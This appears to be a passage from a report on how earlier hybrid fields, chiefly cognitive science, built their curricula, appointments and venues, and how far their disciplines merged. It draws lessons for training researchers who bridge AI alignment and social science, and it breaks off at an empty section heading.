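# What cognitive science, bioinformatics and computational social science teach about training researchers who bridge AI and social science

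## What is being compared, and how to tell exchange from borrowing

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want, and to check that they do. Much of it is engineering, but alignment researchers also need to know a good deal about how people judge, what misleads them, and what they want on reflection. Social scientists have methods for studying these questions. Someone has to bring the two kinds of knowledge together, and universities have tried to train people for similar jobs before, in fields that combine computing with the study of the mind, molecular biology or society.

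People come into alignment first as a source of training data. Irving and Askell (2019) describe the basic method in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Developers ask people many questions about which action or outcome is better, train a model to predict the answers, and then optimise the AI system to do well according to that model. The result can only be as good as the answers, and people have biases, gaps in their knowledge and limited time to think. Wording may matter too. "Do you prefer A or B?" might draw a worse answer than the same question with an argument attached. Finding out whether it does takes human-subjects research rather than more computing. Such research collects data directly from people by experiment, survey, interview or fieldwork.

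People also oversee AI systems. In debate, a proposed method, two systems argue over a question and a human judge picks the winner. A good judge may reach answers she could not have found alone, because she can follow an argument she could not have made. A judge prone to confirmation bias may pick whichever system argues for what she already believes. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps when the judge's ability is above some threshold and harms when it is below, though they call this an intuition.

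A news feed trained on clicks and likes can show readers exactly what they click on and still not give them what they would choose if they thought about it. Whether the two differ is a fact about the readers, so nobody can find out by inspecting the software.

### Three earlier fields

A hybrid field combines the methods of two or more established disciplines. In all three fields compared here, one of those disciplines is computing.

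Cognitive science joined psychology, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology with artificial intelligence. It grew out of work in the 1950s and got its name and its own society in the 1970s. It aimed to explain the mind, starting from the hypothesis that thinking is a kind of computation. *The Drivers of Interdisciplinary Research*, from the US National Academies, lists it among the fields that formed around questions no single discipline could answer.

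Bioinformatics joined molecular biology with computer science and statistics. Biologists were comparing protein sequences by computer in the 1960s, but the field grew rapidly in the 1990s, when the Human Genome Project began producing far more DNA sequence than anyone could read by eye. From the start, it had the practical purpose of storing, comparing and interpreting those data.

Computational social science combines computer science with sociology, political science and related fields. People had simulated societies on computers for decades, but the field in its present form dates from the late 2000s, when phones and websites were already recording what millions of people did. It studies social behaviour through such records.

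All three fields lasted long enough to get a name, a literature and a place in universities. We can't tell from them how often attempts to combine disciplines fail, because most of the failures are forgotten.

### Curriculum, appointments and venues

Anyone building a hybrid field has to decide what its students will study, who will employ them afterwards, and where they will publish.

The main curriculum choice is between a full degree in the new subject and a degree in an old one with some extra courses. Appointments depend on the home department, the single-discipline department that admits a student, or employs and promotes a researcher. A university can leave bridging researchers in a home department, or it can create a joint appointment, which is one academic post shared by two departments that both have a say in pay, duties or promotion. It can also put them in a core facility, a unit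 that does technical work, such as data analysis, for many research groups. A venue is a journal or conference where a field publishes and judges its work. Founding a new venue helps authors find reviewers who understand both halves of a paper, but it also helps them avoid specialists who would have spotted problems in one half.

These arrangements are a large part of what keeps disciplines apart. In *Trading Zone*, the historian of science Peter Galison observed that even within physics, experimenters, theorists and instrument makers each had their own journals and conferences, and many universities admitted graduate students specifically as theorists or experimenters. Doing both theory and experiment was so rare that physicists made a hero of Enrico Fermi for it.

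Venues also produce the records that are easiest to trace. Bibliometrics, the study of a field through counts of its authors, papers and citations, can show that computer scientists cite psychologists, but not that they understood what they cited.

### Working side by side and working together

In multidisciplinary work, several disciplines study one subject side by side, each in its own way, while interdisciplinary work combines their concepts and methods. Klein (2017) makes the same distinction, between juxtaposition and integration, in *Typologies of Interdisciplinarity*, a survey of classification schemes going back to 1970. A geologist who dates the soil for an archaeological dig is doing multidisciplinary work. As an example of interdisciplinary work, the National Academies give string theory, where physicists and mathematicians pursued questions that brought new insights to both fields.

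*Cross-Disciplinary Research on Learning and Instruction* acknowledges that there are no agreed definitions, and it counts as interdisciplinary everything from borrowing a method for a single question to building frameworks that hold across disciplines. That range is too wide to help much in judging a training programme, so this report uses two narrower terms. Methodological exchange happens when methods pass between disciplines together with the checks that make them trustworthy, and change routine practice in at least one discipline. Shallow borrowing happens when researchers take a term, theory, dataset or tool from another discipline without those checks.

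Borrowing from another field is a problem only when it is shallow. Biologists took electron microscopy and x-ray crystallography from the physical sciences, and techniques like these can become so ordinary in the new field that people forget where they came from.

### Trading zones

Galison asked how experimenters and theorists get anything done together if they disagree about what exists and what counts as proof. He drew on anthropology to argue that scientists do much the same as peoples with very little in common who manage to trade, often using a stripped-down contact language. A trading zone is a setting in which groups cooperate through a limited shared language while each keeps its own view of the world. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison calls the key idea "incomplete coordination". Two people trading a salt shaker for a statuette only have to agree on the swap, even if one thinks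 the statuette is sacred and the other thinks it is pretty.

A trading zone can be tiny. Around 1990, mathematicians and string theorists each counted the curves of a certain type in a certain mathematical space, using methods that made no sense to the other group. The mathematicians got 2,682,549,425 and the physicists got 317,206,375. Then the mathematicians found a bug in their program, and their corrected figure matched the physicists'. Galison says that at that moment the two groups shared only that number. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed, and within a few years the two sides were debating whether to train students who could move between them. Some contact languages grow until newcomers can learn them as a mother tongue, as students now do with biochemistry. Others die out. After 1945, nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists had high hopes for "neutronics",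 but the field more or less vanished.

On this account, a bridging researcher needs to know rather little about the second field. In the 1960s, for example, James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote a two-volume textbook on quantum field theory. The first volume gave experimenters rules for calculating with Feynman diagrams, pictures that stand for terms in a calculation about particles, and left the proofs to the second volume, which was for theorists. Readers of the first volume could do some very hard calculations without knowing why the rules worked.

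But the first volume also left out most of the discussion of exceptions and mathematical difficulties, which teaches users where a rule stops working. Experimenters could manage without it because they had theorists to ask. At Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, the two groups met at a joint seminar every Friday and over lunch in the cafeteria. Thin agreement makes trade possible, but it also makes shallow borrowing easy. A computer scientist who takes a scale from a psychology paper often has no psychologist nearby to ask about it.

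### Interactional expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise, enough skill to add to a science, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk a field's language without being able to do its work.

Collins himself is the standard example. He was not a physicist, but he spent years among the physicists building LIGO, a gravitational-wave detector. In 2000 he argued with the project's director, Barry Barish, who held that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the required level, so the 4-kilometre machine needed only its extra length. Collins asked the kind of question a physicist would ask, which was whether the prototype had been running in the "power-recycled" set-up that the big machine would need. It had not, and Barish granted that the new set-up could bring new noise, though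 only of a dull technical kind.

He later passed as a physicist in a blind test in which judges compared written answers. The test was easier for him because it included no mathematics and editors removed giveaways of style. His skill in talking about physics did not enable him to do it. When he tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, he ended up in another heated argument with the physicists, and Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call that attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

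Collins had nearly a decade of immersion before the test, but Collins and Evans estimate that more ordinary fieldworkers need one or two years to acquire interactional expertise. They don't count classroom teaching, because they think it produces expertise in science as taught in classrooms. They also suggest a minimum standard: someone with interactional expertise knows, without having to ask, which publications the specialists take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his claimed sightings of gravitational waves to gamma-ray bursts, and the gravitational wave community ignored it. An outsider who found the paper in a library would have had no way of knowing that. A machine learning researcher who picks a psychological theory out of a database search has much the same problem in judging whether psychologists take it seriously.

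Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) want a looser definition of interactional expertise that would cover anyone able to interact interestingly and productively with specialists, partly so that science can draw on more kinds of people. Collins and Evans reply that many people wrongly believe they understand a field, and that a loose definition can't identify them. They similarly complain that people invoke "trading zone" to soothe worries about communication without examining how it works. Plaisance and Kennedy may well be right about who should be heard, but the stricter standard seems the better guide for training people to carry methods between fields, because the danger there is that they will confidently misuse those methods.

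The theory doesn't require everyone to put in ten years. After fallout from Chernobyl landed on the Cumbrian fells, government scientists needed local farmers' knowledge of sheep and rainwater but were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans argue that only one side had to learn the other's language to combine the two kinds of knowledge, and that it should have been the scientists. A go-between who translates for both sides needs both languages. By that reasoning, an alignment team could manage with one psychologist who has learned the language of machine learning, provided she can still run a proper experiment and her colleagues listen to her. The evidence comes from a few case studies and the experience of one unusually persistent sociologist, so the figures in years are a rough guide at best.

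### Four tests of durable exchange

Neither idea gives a way to tell whether a method has moved safely into another field and stayed there. The four working tests below are original to this reference, and nobody has validated them as a scale.

1. Traffic runs both ways.
2. The method arrives with its checks.
3. It outlasts its founders and first funding.
4. It changes routine practice in a home discipline.

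Wartime radar does well on most of these. The physicist Julian Schwinger gave radio engineers usable rules for microwave circuits. From the engineers, he learned to replace a complicated component with a simple one that had the same input and output, and to ignore everything else. Galison traces Schwinger's later work on renormalization, a way of getting finite predictions out of quantum theory, to that habit. The engineers had much less prestige than the theorists, but their way of working still changed theoretical physics.

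"Checks" here include proofs, control groups and blind prediction tests, in which teams predict results that the organisers know or will soon measure but hide from the teams. A method can be worth having without meeting every criterion. Electron microscopy would have been a major advance for biology even if physics had gained nothing in return.

In this invented example, based on the real practice of giving personality questionnaires to language models, a computer science laboratory wants to know whether its chatbot is agreeable. It finds a ten-item questionnaire answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five items describe an agreeable person and five describe a disagreeable one. Psychologists reverse the scores on the second five, so that a 4 counts as a 2. The laboratory finds the reverse scoring fiddly, so it drops those five items, gets an average of 4 on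 the rest and announces that its chatbot is agreeable.

If the laboratory had kept all ten items, it would have noticed that the chatbot answered 4 to all of them, including "I enjoy picking fights." With the backward items reverse-scored, the full score is 3, the middle of the scale. The chatbot agrees with whatever statement it gets, which the backward items were included to detect. Even a score without this bias would leave open the question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its users say it measures. Psychologists can check people's scores against the accounts of friends and colleagues, but the laboratory has no similar check for its chatbot.

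Now suppose the laboratory hires a psychologist. She restores the missing items and checks whether scores predict anything the chatbot does, such as giving in when a user insists on a wrong answer. They don't, so she drops the questionnaire and measures that behavior directly. The laboratory has adopted psychology's way of checking a measure, even though it no longer uses the questionnaire. If her former colleagues in psychology then copy the laboratory's practice of trying each item in hundreds of rewordings, each field has learned from the other.

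The other two tests take years because they depend on what happens after the grant runs out and the psychologist leaves. The checks have become standard practice if new staff who never met her still compare every measure with behaviour, and reviewers at machine learning conferences send back papers that skip the step. If the laboratory's next paper reports an unchecked average from five items, the checks depended on her.

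## Cognitive science: how the first departments and degrees were built

In the 1940s most American experimental psychologists studied behaviour and avoided talk of the mind, because nobody can observe another person's thoughts. George Miller learned this approach at Harvard but later stopped believing in it. In 1960 he and the psychologist Jerome Bruner opened the Harvard Center for Cognitive Studies. Miller (2003) recalls in *The cognitive revolution* that the center was easy to set up. Bruner's research group already called itself the Cognition Project, so they changed "project" to "center". The Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, gave a grant, and a Harvard dean found them space.

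Miller considers the Center a success because its young graduates became important psychologists who weren't afraid of words like "mind" and "memory". That was a change within psychology, but some of the Center's people went on to build the new field elsewhere. Don Norman spent four years there before moving to the University of California, San Diego, where, according to MDWiki's *Don Norman*, he eventually became founding chair of the cognitive science department.

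### The Sloan programme

Groups at other universities were doing similar work under other names. According to Miller, the name didn't matter until 1976, when the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American research funder, became interested. Sloan had just finished a successful programme in neuroscience, and two of its vice-presidents wanted to connect the study of the brain with the study of the mind. They settled on "cognitive science", the name used at San Diego.

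In 1977 Miller learned that a member of Sloan's staff had been talking to Marvin Minsky and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and might recommend putting the money into artificial intelligence. Miller argued, "shamelessly" as he put it, that Sloan would end up buying computers and that AI was only part of a larger movement. His lobbying helped make cognitive science a broader field. Sloan welcomed the case for spreading its money more widely because it was already sensitive to the charge that it had become part of MIT's endowment.

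Sloan then had a committee describe the state of the field in 1978. The committee met once, in Kansas City, and quickly discovered that each member knew their own discipline and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After some hours, the experts in one field were no longer willing to judge another. Each member summarised their own field, and Miller and two co-editors "patched together" the report.

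Its only figure is a hexagon, with psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy at the corners. Miller considered the first three central and the others peripheral. The committee drew lines between eleven of the fifteen possible pairs, where researchers were already using the tools of both disciplines. Psycholinguistics, for example, connected psychology with linguistics. By 2003 Miller believed there was respectable research on all fifteen pairs. Each line joins only two disciplines, so nobody has to master all six to work on one. Judging by the meeting in Kansas City, hardly anyone could have.

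Sloan accepted the report and gave grants to several universities, on condition that they used the money to promote communication between disciplines. Miller gives no sums, but Stillings (1993), in *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*, a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), describes large grants for setting up research centres, as well as three conferences on how to teach the subject. One of the smaller grants went to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell's medical school, who used it to start what became cognitive neuroscience. San Diego's grant led to a conference in August 1979 that was also the first annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, as Abrahamsen and Bechtel recount in *History and core themes*. A year later the society took over the journal *Cognitive Science*, which had started in 1977.

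Miller claims only modest results for the Sloan programme. Many scholars became familiar with and tolerant of work in other disciplines, and interdisciplinary seminars flourished for several years. Sloan didn't follow the programme up, and some veterans doubt that it succeeded. A seminar series can easily end with its grant, but a department is harder to close because it has its own budget, posts and students.

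### Two doctorates at San Diego

UC San Diego decided in 1986 to create a cognitive science department, which its *Department History* describes as the first in the world. The university kept its existing interdisciplinary PhD, so it still offers two ways to earn a doctorate in the subject. The table is based on the university's catalogue entry, *Cognitive Science*.

| | Department PhD | Joint PhD |
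|---|---|---|
| Admission | The cognitive science department admits the student directly | One of eight home departments admits the student, who applies to the joint programme later, preferably in the second or third year |
| Common core | Three foundation courses, on brain, behaviour and computation, and two quarters of a shared seminar | Two of the same three courses, and three quarters of the seminar |
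| Further courses | At least four, plus one in statistics and one in programming | Everything the home department requires, plus a second specialism: usually six outside courses or the equivalent of a year in an outside laboratory |
| Early research | Three quarters of work in at least two laboratories, then a year-long project | Set by the home department |
| Time | Candidacy by the end of year four, and at most seven years of university support | The home department's limits, with six years as the norm |
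| Title | PhD in Cognitive Science | For example, PhD in Linguistics and Cognitive Science |

Direct admission protects the student's time because she has only one set of requirements to meet. It also introduces her to the different disciplines before she has picked up the habits of any one of them. The laboratory rotations matter as much as the courses. A student who arrives as a programmer may spend a quarter running experiments on people, alongside colleagues who do it every day and will notice her mistakes. But she gives up depth in an older field. Three foundation courses won't make her a linguist, and a linguistics department that is hiring may well prefer a candidate it recognises as one.

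The joint degree protects that depth. A student based in psychology has to satisfy psychologists that she can do psychology, and her degree names psychology when she looks for work. The joint degree also requires the equivalent of about a year of extra study, sometimes more. For instance, the catalogue suggests that a student who wants computer science as her second specialism but lacks the background should take undergraduate courses first. Each student's dissertation committee has two members from outside her home department and at least three from within it, and she must convince them all that her project is both sound and interdisciplinary.

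Collins and Evans's standard for learning a field's language is a year or two of immersion. A year in an outside laboratory might just meet that standard, but six courses would not. San Diego treats the two as equivalent. A list of requirements doesn't show which route produces better researchers, and a comparison of graduates' careers would also be hard to interpret because students choose their own route.

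The National Science Foundation gave the new department $550,000 for traineeships from July 1993 to June 1998, meant to free students to concentrate on demanding coursework and experiments. The department wanted to unify research on the brain, behaviour and computation. After three years, it reported that its advanced students were writing "insightful and publishable papers" across all three. It made this claim in the summary of a funded proposal, which includes no count of the papers or comparison with other students. The foundation also funded trainees at the University of Arizona, where every student belonged to a department of linguistics, psychology or philosophy, so it was evidently willing to fund students in either a dedicated department or existing ones.

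### Degrees run between departments

Few universities followed San Diego in creating a department. The 1993 workshop drew on eighteen invited academics, a survey of fifteen programmes, and lists showing more than forty undergraduate programmes in the United States. Brown and MIT also had departments, but most programmes ran across departments and borrowed their staff.

Stillings writes that founders of cognitive science programmes had to persuade departments to let people take on extra duties or accept joint appointments, while the departments worried about losing students, money, space and new posts. Some of the academics involved began to fear for their tenure or promotion. Even after a university approved a programme, its staff often had to renegotiate teaching and budgets.

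The resulting degree usually relied on courses other departments already taught. In Stillings's example, a student interested in language might take syntax from linguists, psycholinguistics from psychologists and language processing from computer scientists, and then have to connect the three herself, although one course designed for the purpose could have covered much of the same material. The methods that teachers considered essential could fill seven or eight courses, more than half the major. Programmes reduced the load by counting one course towards two requirements, or by letting students choose between logic and programming on the grounds that either gives a feel for formal systems. Graduate schools complained that these students knew about many things but none of them deeply.

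Enrolments were small too, typically 1% or 2% of each year's students, which could mean four or five people at a college with fewer than 2,000 students. These figures come from survey answers and conversation at the workshop, since nobody tracked enrolment nationally.

More than thirty years later, Goldrick, a linguist in Northwestern University's cognitive science programme, described much the same difficulty in the 2025 talk *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field*. The programme has no department, and its dedicated staff amount to half of one faculty post. The major requires 14 courses, two of which exist specifically for its students, and about two more such courses are optional. The other twelve required courses come from departments that have their own majors to look after. Núñez and colleagues also found this pattern across North American degrees.

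Goldrick wants programmes to make better use of the few courses they control. In introductory courses, students would practise moving between disciplines, for example by reading about why English has few words for odours when many other languages have plenty. Ecology, culture or genes might explain the difference. In an advanced course at Northwestern, students who respond to a visiting speaker must explicitly connect the talk to their readings and other courses. The proposal sounds sensible, but Goldrick offers no data on whether students taught this way are better at integrating what they learn.

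Vassar College shows that a cognitive science programme can work without its own department. In 1993 its programme drew staff from five cooperating departments and still required five integrative courses, including one on perception and action with some hands-on robotics. Stillings chose it as an example of a mature programme with strong support from its institution and from outside funders. Staff need time to design and teach such courses, and half a post doesn't provide much.

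### The Parallel Distributed Processing group

San Diego's best-known exchange of methods began before it had a cognitive science department. In the 1970s, most cognitive scientists thought of the mind as something like a computer program that applies explicit rules to symbols. David Rumelhart, a mathematical psychologist at San Diego, and James McClelland, an experimental psychologist who arrived there in 1974, both became dissatisfied with this view. They found out over coffee that they were both trying to model how a word affects the way people see the letters in it.

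Their model was an early neural network, a set of simple units, loosely inspired by brain cells, joined by connections of adjustable strength. Geoffrey Hinton, who had a doctorate in artificial intelligence, came as a visiting scholar in 1978. By January 1982 the three were at the centre of the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group. Physicists, neurobiologists and mathematicians took part, and Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, attended meetings. In 1986 the group published two volumes that have since been cited more than 30,000 times, according to a history published by the Golden Goose Award, a prize for federally funded research with unexpected benefits.

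#### Learning the past tense without a rule

One chapter of those volumes started a long argument. Young children often say "went", then begin to say "goed", and later go back to "went". The usual explanation was that the child had discovered the rule "add -ed" and was overusing it. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, an earlier version of the chapter, Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) asked whether a network without such a rule could learn the past tense.

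The network took in the sound of a verb and produced the sound of its past tense. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh explain that verbs vary in length, so the researchers needed a code of fixed size. They split each word into overlapping runs of three sounds, counting the edges of the word, so that "sing" became edge-s-i, s-i-ng and i-ng-edge. Then they replaced the sounds with features that linguists use, so that a run might become "nasal, stop, end of word". Eleven feature values allow 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 such triples, and the researchers dropped redundant ones to leave 460. The network had 460 units for the verb and another 460 for its past tense. Each unit in the first set was connected to each unit in the second, giving 211,600 connections, all starting at zero.

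To train the network, the researchers gave it a verb, compared its output with the correct past tense and adjusted the connections to any unit that was wrong. They started with ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The University of Edinburgh lecture notes *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'* (2012) report that the network performed well on almost all 420 after 84,000 training steps. During training, it went through a phase of adding -ed to irregular verbs it had previously got right, much as children do.

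#### The linguists' objections

In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a 121-page critique. They argued that the childlike errors came from the training schedule. The network began to overuse -ed when the researchers suddenly gave it hundreds of regular verbs, but children get no such surge of regular verbs around the time they start saying "goed". The network also produced strange past tenses for unfamiliar verbs, such as "membled" for "mail". Because it processed only the sounds of verbs, it had to treat "ring" and "wring" identically, even though one becomes "rang" and the other "wrung". And it could have learned to form the past tense by reversing the verb about as easily as by leaving it unchanged, although no human language works that way.

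Their own view was that people make regular past tenses with a rule and look up irregular ones in memory.

The objections to the network's code bear most directly on training. Rumelhart and McClelland took their sound features from the linguists Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle, but they split words into triples and kept no other record of the order of the sounds. This lost some of what made the linguistics work, which is close to shallow borrowing. A linguist noticed the problem, and both critics also had ties to the new field. Prince and Pinker (1988) signed a reply on an AI mailing list from Brandeis University's cognitive science programme and MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

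#### The replies

Other researchers responded by building better networks, some with an extra layer of units between input and output, while researchers on the critics' side ran experiments. People asked for the past tense of the made-up verb "spling" will readily say "splung", because "spling" resembles real irregular verbs. But they add -ed to an odd-sounding made-up verb like "ploamph" about as willingly as to an ordinary-sounding one like "plip". The original network's regular endings depended much more on resemblance to verbs it had been trained on, so the critics were right about that network on this point.

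Pinker and Prince also said they had never claimed that such networks couldn't learn the past tense in principle. They wanted to know how people do it, which nobody could settle without studying people. McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* sets out where the two accounts disagree. If people have a separate rule, children should acquire it suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, and brain damage could impair it while sparing the memory for irregular verbs. The network account predicts the opposite on all three points.

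With 25 years of hindsight, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the argument, but they thought the model's core ideas had spread to many areas of language research, which now gives more attention to statistical patterns in what people hear and say. The model prompted this change in routine practice even though critics had found serious faults in it. Much of the change came from the argument itself, because modellers had to account for the errors children really make, and defenders of rules had to make predictions precise enough to compare with a running program.

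Methods also moved from cognitive science into computer science. Rumelhart, Hinton and the mathematician Ronald Williams developed backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from a network's errors to adjust connections in every layer. Others had explored related ideas, so it might well have arrived without them. Computers in the 1980s were too slow to do much with it. In 2012 Hinton and two students used it to cut the error rate on an image-recognition task to about 15%, compared with about 25% for other systems. It is still central to how developers train AI systems.

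### How far money, meetings and posts made it possible

Rumelhart and McClelland might have built their first model without any special programme for cognitive science, since they worked in the same psychology department and each had an ordinary NSF grant. Sloan's money brought in people whom a psychology department would not normally have hired. Don Norman used it to gather junior scientists from computer science, physics and neuroscience, including Hinton. Hinton had dropped out of academia after his thesis, and San Diego at first rejected him. Later the Office of Naval Research and a private foundation supported the group, and the 1985 report on past tenses also lists the National Institute of Mental Health as a sponsor. Sloan eventually lost interest, but the work did not depend on any single funder.

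A small meeting seems to have mattered more than the conference that launched the Cognitive Science Society. Two months before that conference, Hinton and the psychologist James Anderson organised an ad hoc gathering at San Diego, where neuroscientists, psychologists, AI researchers, mathematicians and electrical engineers discovered that they were working on related problems. Abrahamsen and Bechtel call the gathering the turning point for neural networks, and it led to a book in 1981.

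None of this depended on a joint appointment in the strict sense. According to UC San Diego (2024), Hinton did his postdoctoral work in the psychology department, where he had a visiting post until 1980. He returned as a visiting assistant professor in spring 1982, and during that stay he, Rumelhart and McClelland planned the opening chapters of the PDP volumes. Rumelhart was still a professor of psychology in 1987 and also co-directed the university's Institute for Cognitive Science, according to UC San Diego's *David Rumelhart named winner of MacArthur Fellowship* (1987). Some members of the group had secure jobs in a home department, outsiders had temporary ones, and the group had a place to meet.

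We shouldn't expect the same result from every university that tries this. Sloan paid for centres at several universities, and the PDP group is famous because it succeeded. The money and the visiting posts probably made the exchange possible, but they can't explain why it happened at San Diego in particular.

The group did its early work before the department existed, since the university only decided to create it in the year the two volumes came out. By the end of the 1980s Rumelhart had gone to Stanford, McClelland to Carnegie Mellon and Hinton to Toronto, but the department kept teaching the method. In 1993 its undergraduates were taking a year-long sequence in modelling, in which they programmed both symbolic models and neural networks.

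## Cognitive science: how far the disciplines merged

By 2019, cognitive science had a 42-year-old journal and a 40-year-old society. That year, in *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen, Gao and colleagues (2019) concluded that it had failed to become "a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field". Eleven commentaries followed in *Topics in Cognitive Science*. Several commentators rejected this conclusion but accepted most of the numbers behind it.

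### Four indicators

Two of the indicators came from publications. Núñez and colleagues recorded the authors' affiliations for all 1,020 articles that *Cognitive Science* had published since 2000, and traced which journals it cited and which cited it in 2000, 2007 and 2014. For the other two, they looked up where the staff of cognitive science departments had earned their doctorates and which courses undergraduates had to take.

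Psychology came out well ahead on both publication measures. Bender (2019) defends the field in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* and calls psychology's overrepresentation in the journal "unquestionable", but she warns that these measures are coarse. Anthropologists who study thinking often work outside anthropology departments and publish outside anthropology journals. Her example is an article on how people in rural Madagascar understand death. More than half of its 51 references were to anthropology, but only two of those had appeared in anthropology journals, so a count by journal would miss nearly all of them.

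A deeper problem with the citation analysis is that its method allows each journal only one place. Núñez and colleagues used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the most similar journals and groups into a single tree, with each journal on one branch. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, objects that a journal drawing on several disciplines ought to connect to several branches. Since most authors in *Cognitive Science* trained in psychology and cite what they know, the method was always likely to put the journal on the psychology branch. Schunn also sees in the results that, between 2000 and 2014, the main cognitive science journals formed a tighter group and moved further away from the traditional cognitive psychology journals.

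Most of the departments' staff had doctorates in the older disciplines, and Bender notes that none had trained in anthropology. In mathematics or linguistics, by contrast, staff normally hold a doctorate in the subject they teach. Some hiring from other disciplines was unavoidable, because only a handful of universities have ever had departments that award a PhD in cognitive science. The mix of disciplines also varied a great deal, with Rensselaer leaning towards psychology, Johns Hopkins towards linguistics and Central European University towards neuroscience. Schunn thinks such specialisation is sensible, since a small department can't cover six disciplines well. It also spreads the risk, because a cut in neuroscience funding would hurt every department if they all relied on neuroscience.

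Núñez and colleagues compared the curricula of bachelor's degrees in cognitive science at 33 North American institutions. Only eight (24%) made more than half of the required coursework explicitly about cognitive science. At eighteen (55%), the share was a quarter or less, and seven of those (21% of the total) required no such course.

These figures depend on labels, because a course counted only if it had a cognitive science code or "cognitive science" in its title. The count would leave out a seminar on language and the brain taught jointly by a linguist and a neuroscientist under a linguistics code, but include an ordinary programming course with a cognitive science code. Labelling is a less likely explanation for the lack of a common core. No institution had anthropology among its core requirements, and no discipline, not even psychology, was a core requirement at more than 80% of them.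 Núñez and colleagues ask what employers should expect a graduate to know. Employers can't tell from the degree title whether a graduate has learned to program, run an experiment or analyse a sentence.

Lombrozo (2025), who directs Princeton's programme, says in *Challenges and Opportunities for Cognitive Science in Higher Education* that even universities with a cognitive science department often need other departments' courses to fill out the curriculum. She also thinks the field's variety is worth supporting, so she would presumably not want a single national syllabus.

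### Who wrote for the journal

Psychologists came to dominate the journal *Cognitive Science* only after its early years. Schunn, Crowley and Okada (2005), in *Cognitive Science: Interdisciplinarity Now and Then*, found that 41% of first authors in the journal's first five years came from computer science departments. By 2002, psychology departments accounted for 64%. No first author had come from an anthropology department, although the journal had added anthropology to its subtitle in 1997.

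*Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (Gentner, 2019) repeats a count that Gentner first published in 2010. Psychologists rose from about a quarter of authors in the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1978 to over half in 2008, and at that rate all its authors would be psychologists by 2038. She counted only the first two issues from one year in each decade. Early issues had three to five articles, so the 1978 figure is based on about ten papers at most.

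*Multidisciplinary Flux and Multiple Research Traditions Within Cognitive Science* (Cooper, 2019) tracks the fields that authors listed on submissions to the journal. According to Gentner's report of the figures, psychology's share fell from 78.0% in 2002–2006 to 70.7% in 2015–2019. Over the same period, AI and computer science fell from 25.3% to 11.6%, while linguistics rose from 21.3% to 25.2%, although much of that gain was in psycholinguistics. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because authors could list several fields.

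The main change in these later years was that the share from AI and computer science fell by more than half. Psychology's share was already very high in 2002 and then fell slightly, so Gentner's term for the long-term change, a "psychology takeover", doesn't describe this period well.

The two fields' reading habits had already separated. *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level* (Leydesdorff and Goldstone, 2012) analysed 904 documents published in *Cognitive Science* from 1980 to 2011 and their 43,952 references, and grouped journals that tended to appear in the same reference lists. In the 1980s, authors were building a literature distinct from those of the parent disciplines. In the 1990s, they combined cognitive psychology with work on language, child development, computation and philosophy. In the 2000s, the journal moved back towards cognitive psychology. The evidence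 for this last shift is fairly weak, since the journal's strongest link to any group was only 0.21 on a scale that runs up to 1, and some of the maps changed with the software's settings.

AI, by contrast, became its own specialty. Its main journals developed a shared citation pattern between 1986 and 1988, and the field later built its own departments, curricula and conferences. Leydesdorff and Goldstone also compared the journals that *Artificial Intelligence* and *Cognitive Science* cited most in 2011. The only journal on both lists was the general journal *Science*.

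In *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science*, Goldstone and Leydesdorff (2006) found that articles published in the journal *Cognitive Science* in 2004 cited mainly psychology and its neighbours. Researchers in a much wider range of fields cited the journal, including some in computing.

### Newer counts that suggest more mixing

Two more recent analyses reach a more optimistic conclusion by leaving out departments. *Formalizing Interdisciplinary Collaboration in the CogSci Community* (Oey, DeStefano and colleagues, 2020) covers 11,553 papers and abstracts from the society's annual conference between 2000 and 2019. It maps who wrote with whom, and uses a topic model, a program that sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together, to place each author among 100 topics. Over those years, tight cliques of co-authors became less common, a growing share of authors belonged to one connected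 network, and clusters of authors by topic became harder to separate. The topic clusters did not become harder to separate at a comparable conference on vision.

Oey and colleagues concluded that the field had become more interdisciplinary. But their method doesn't record anyone's discipline, and a conference that was filling up with psychologists could produce much the same pattern, because its authors would work on more similar topics and have more colleagues in common. The study can show that groups became less separate, but not whether the disciplines merged or one gradually replaced the others.

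They also found that people who had already written together were more likely to do so again the next year if their interests differed, and took this as a sign that lasting collaborations cross disciplines. But the pattern may arise because prolific authors are more likely to return. The model inferred authors' interests from everything they had published at that year's conference, so two people whose only paper was a joint one would look almost identical. Co-authors who looked different must have had other papers there too.

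Alaşehir's doctoral thesis, *Bilişsel Bilimde Disiplinlerarasılık*, compared the wording of documents from cognitive science and its parent disciplines, and reports balanced engagement with psychology, philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Similar wording is useful evidence that people discuss the same things, but it would also appear if they borrowed terms without the checks that go with them.

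### Why other disciplines drifted away

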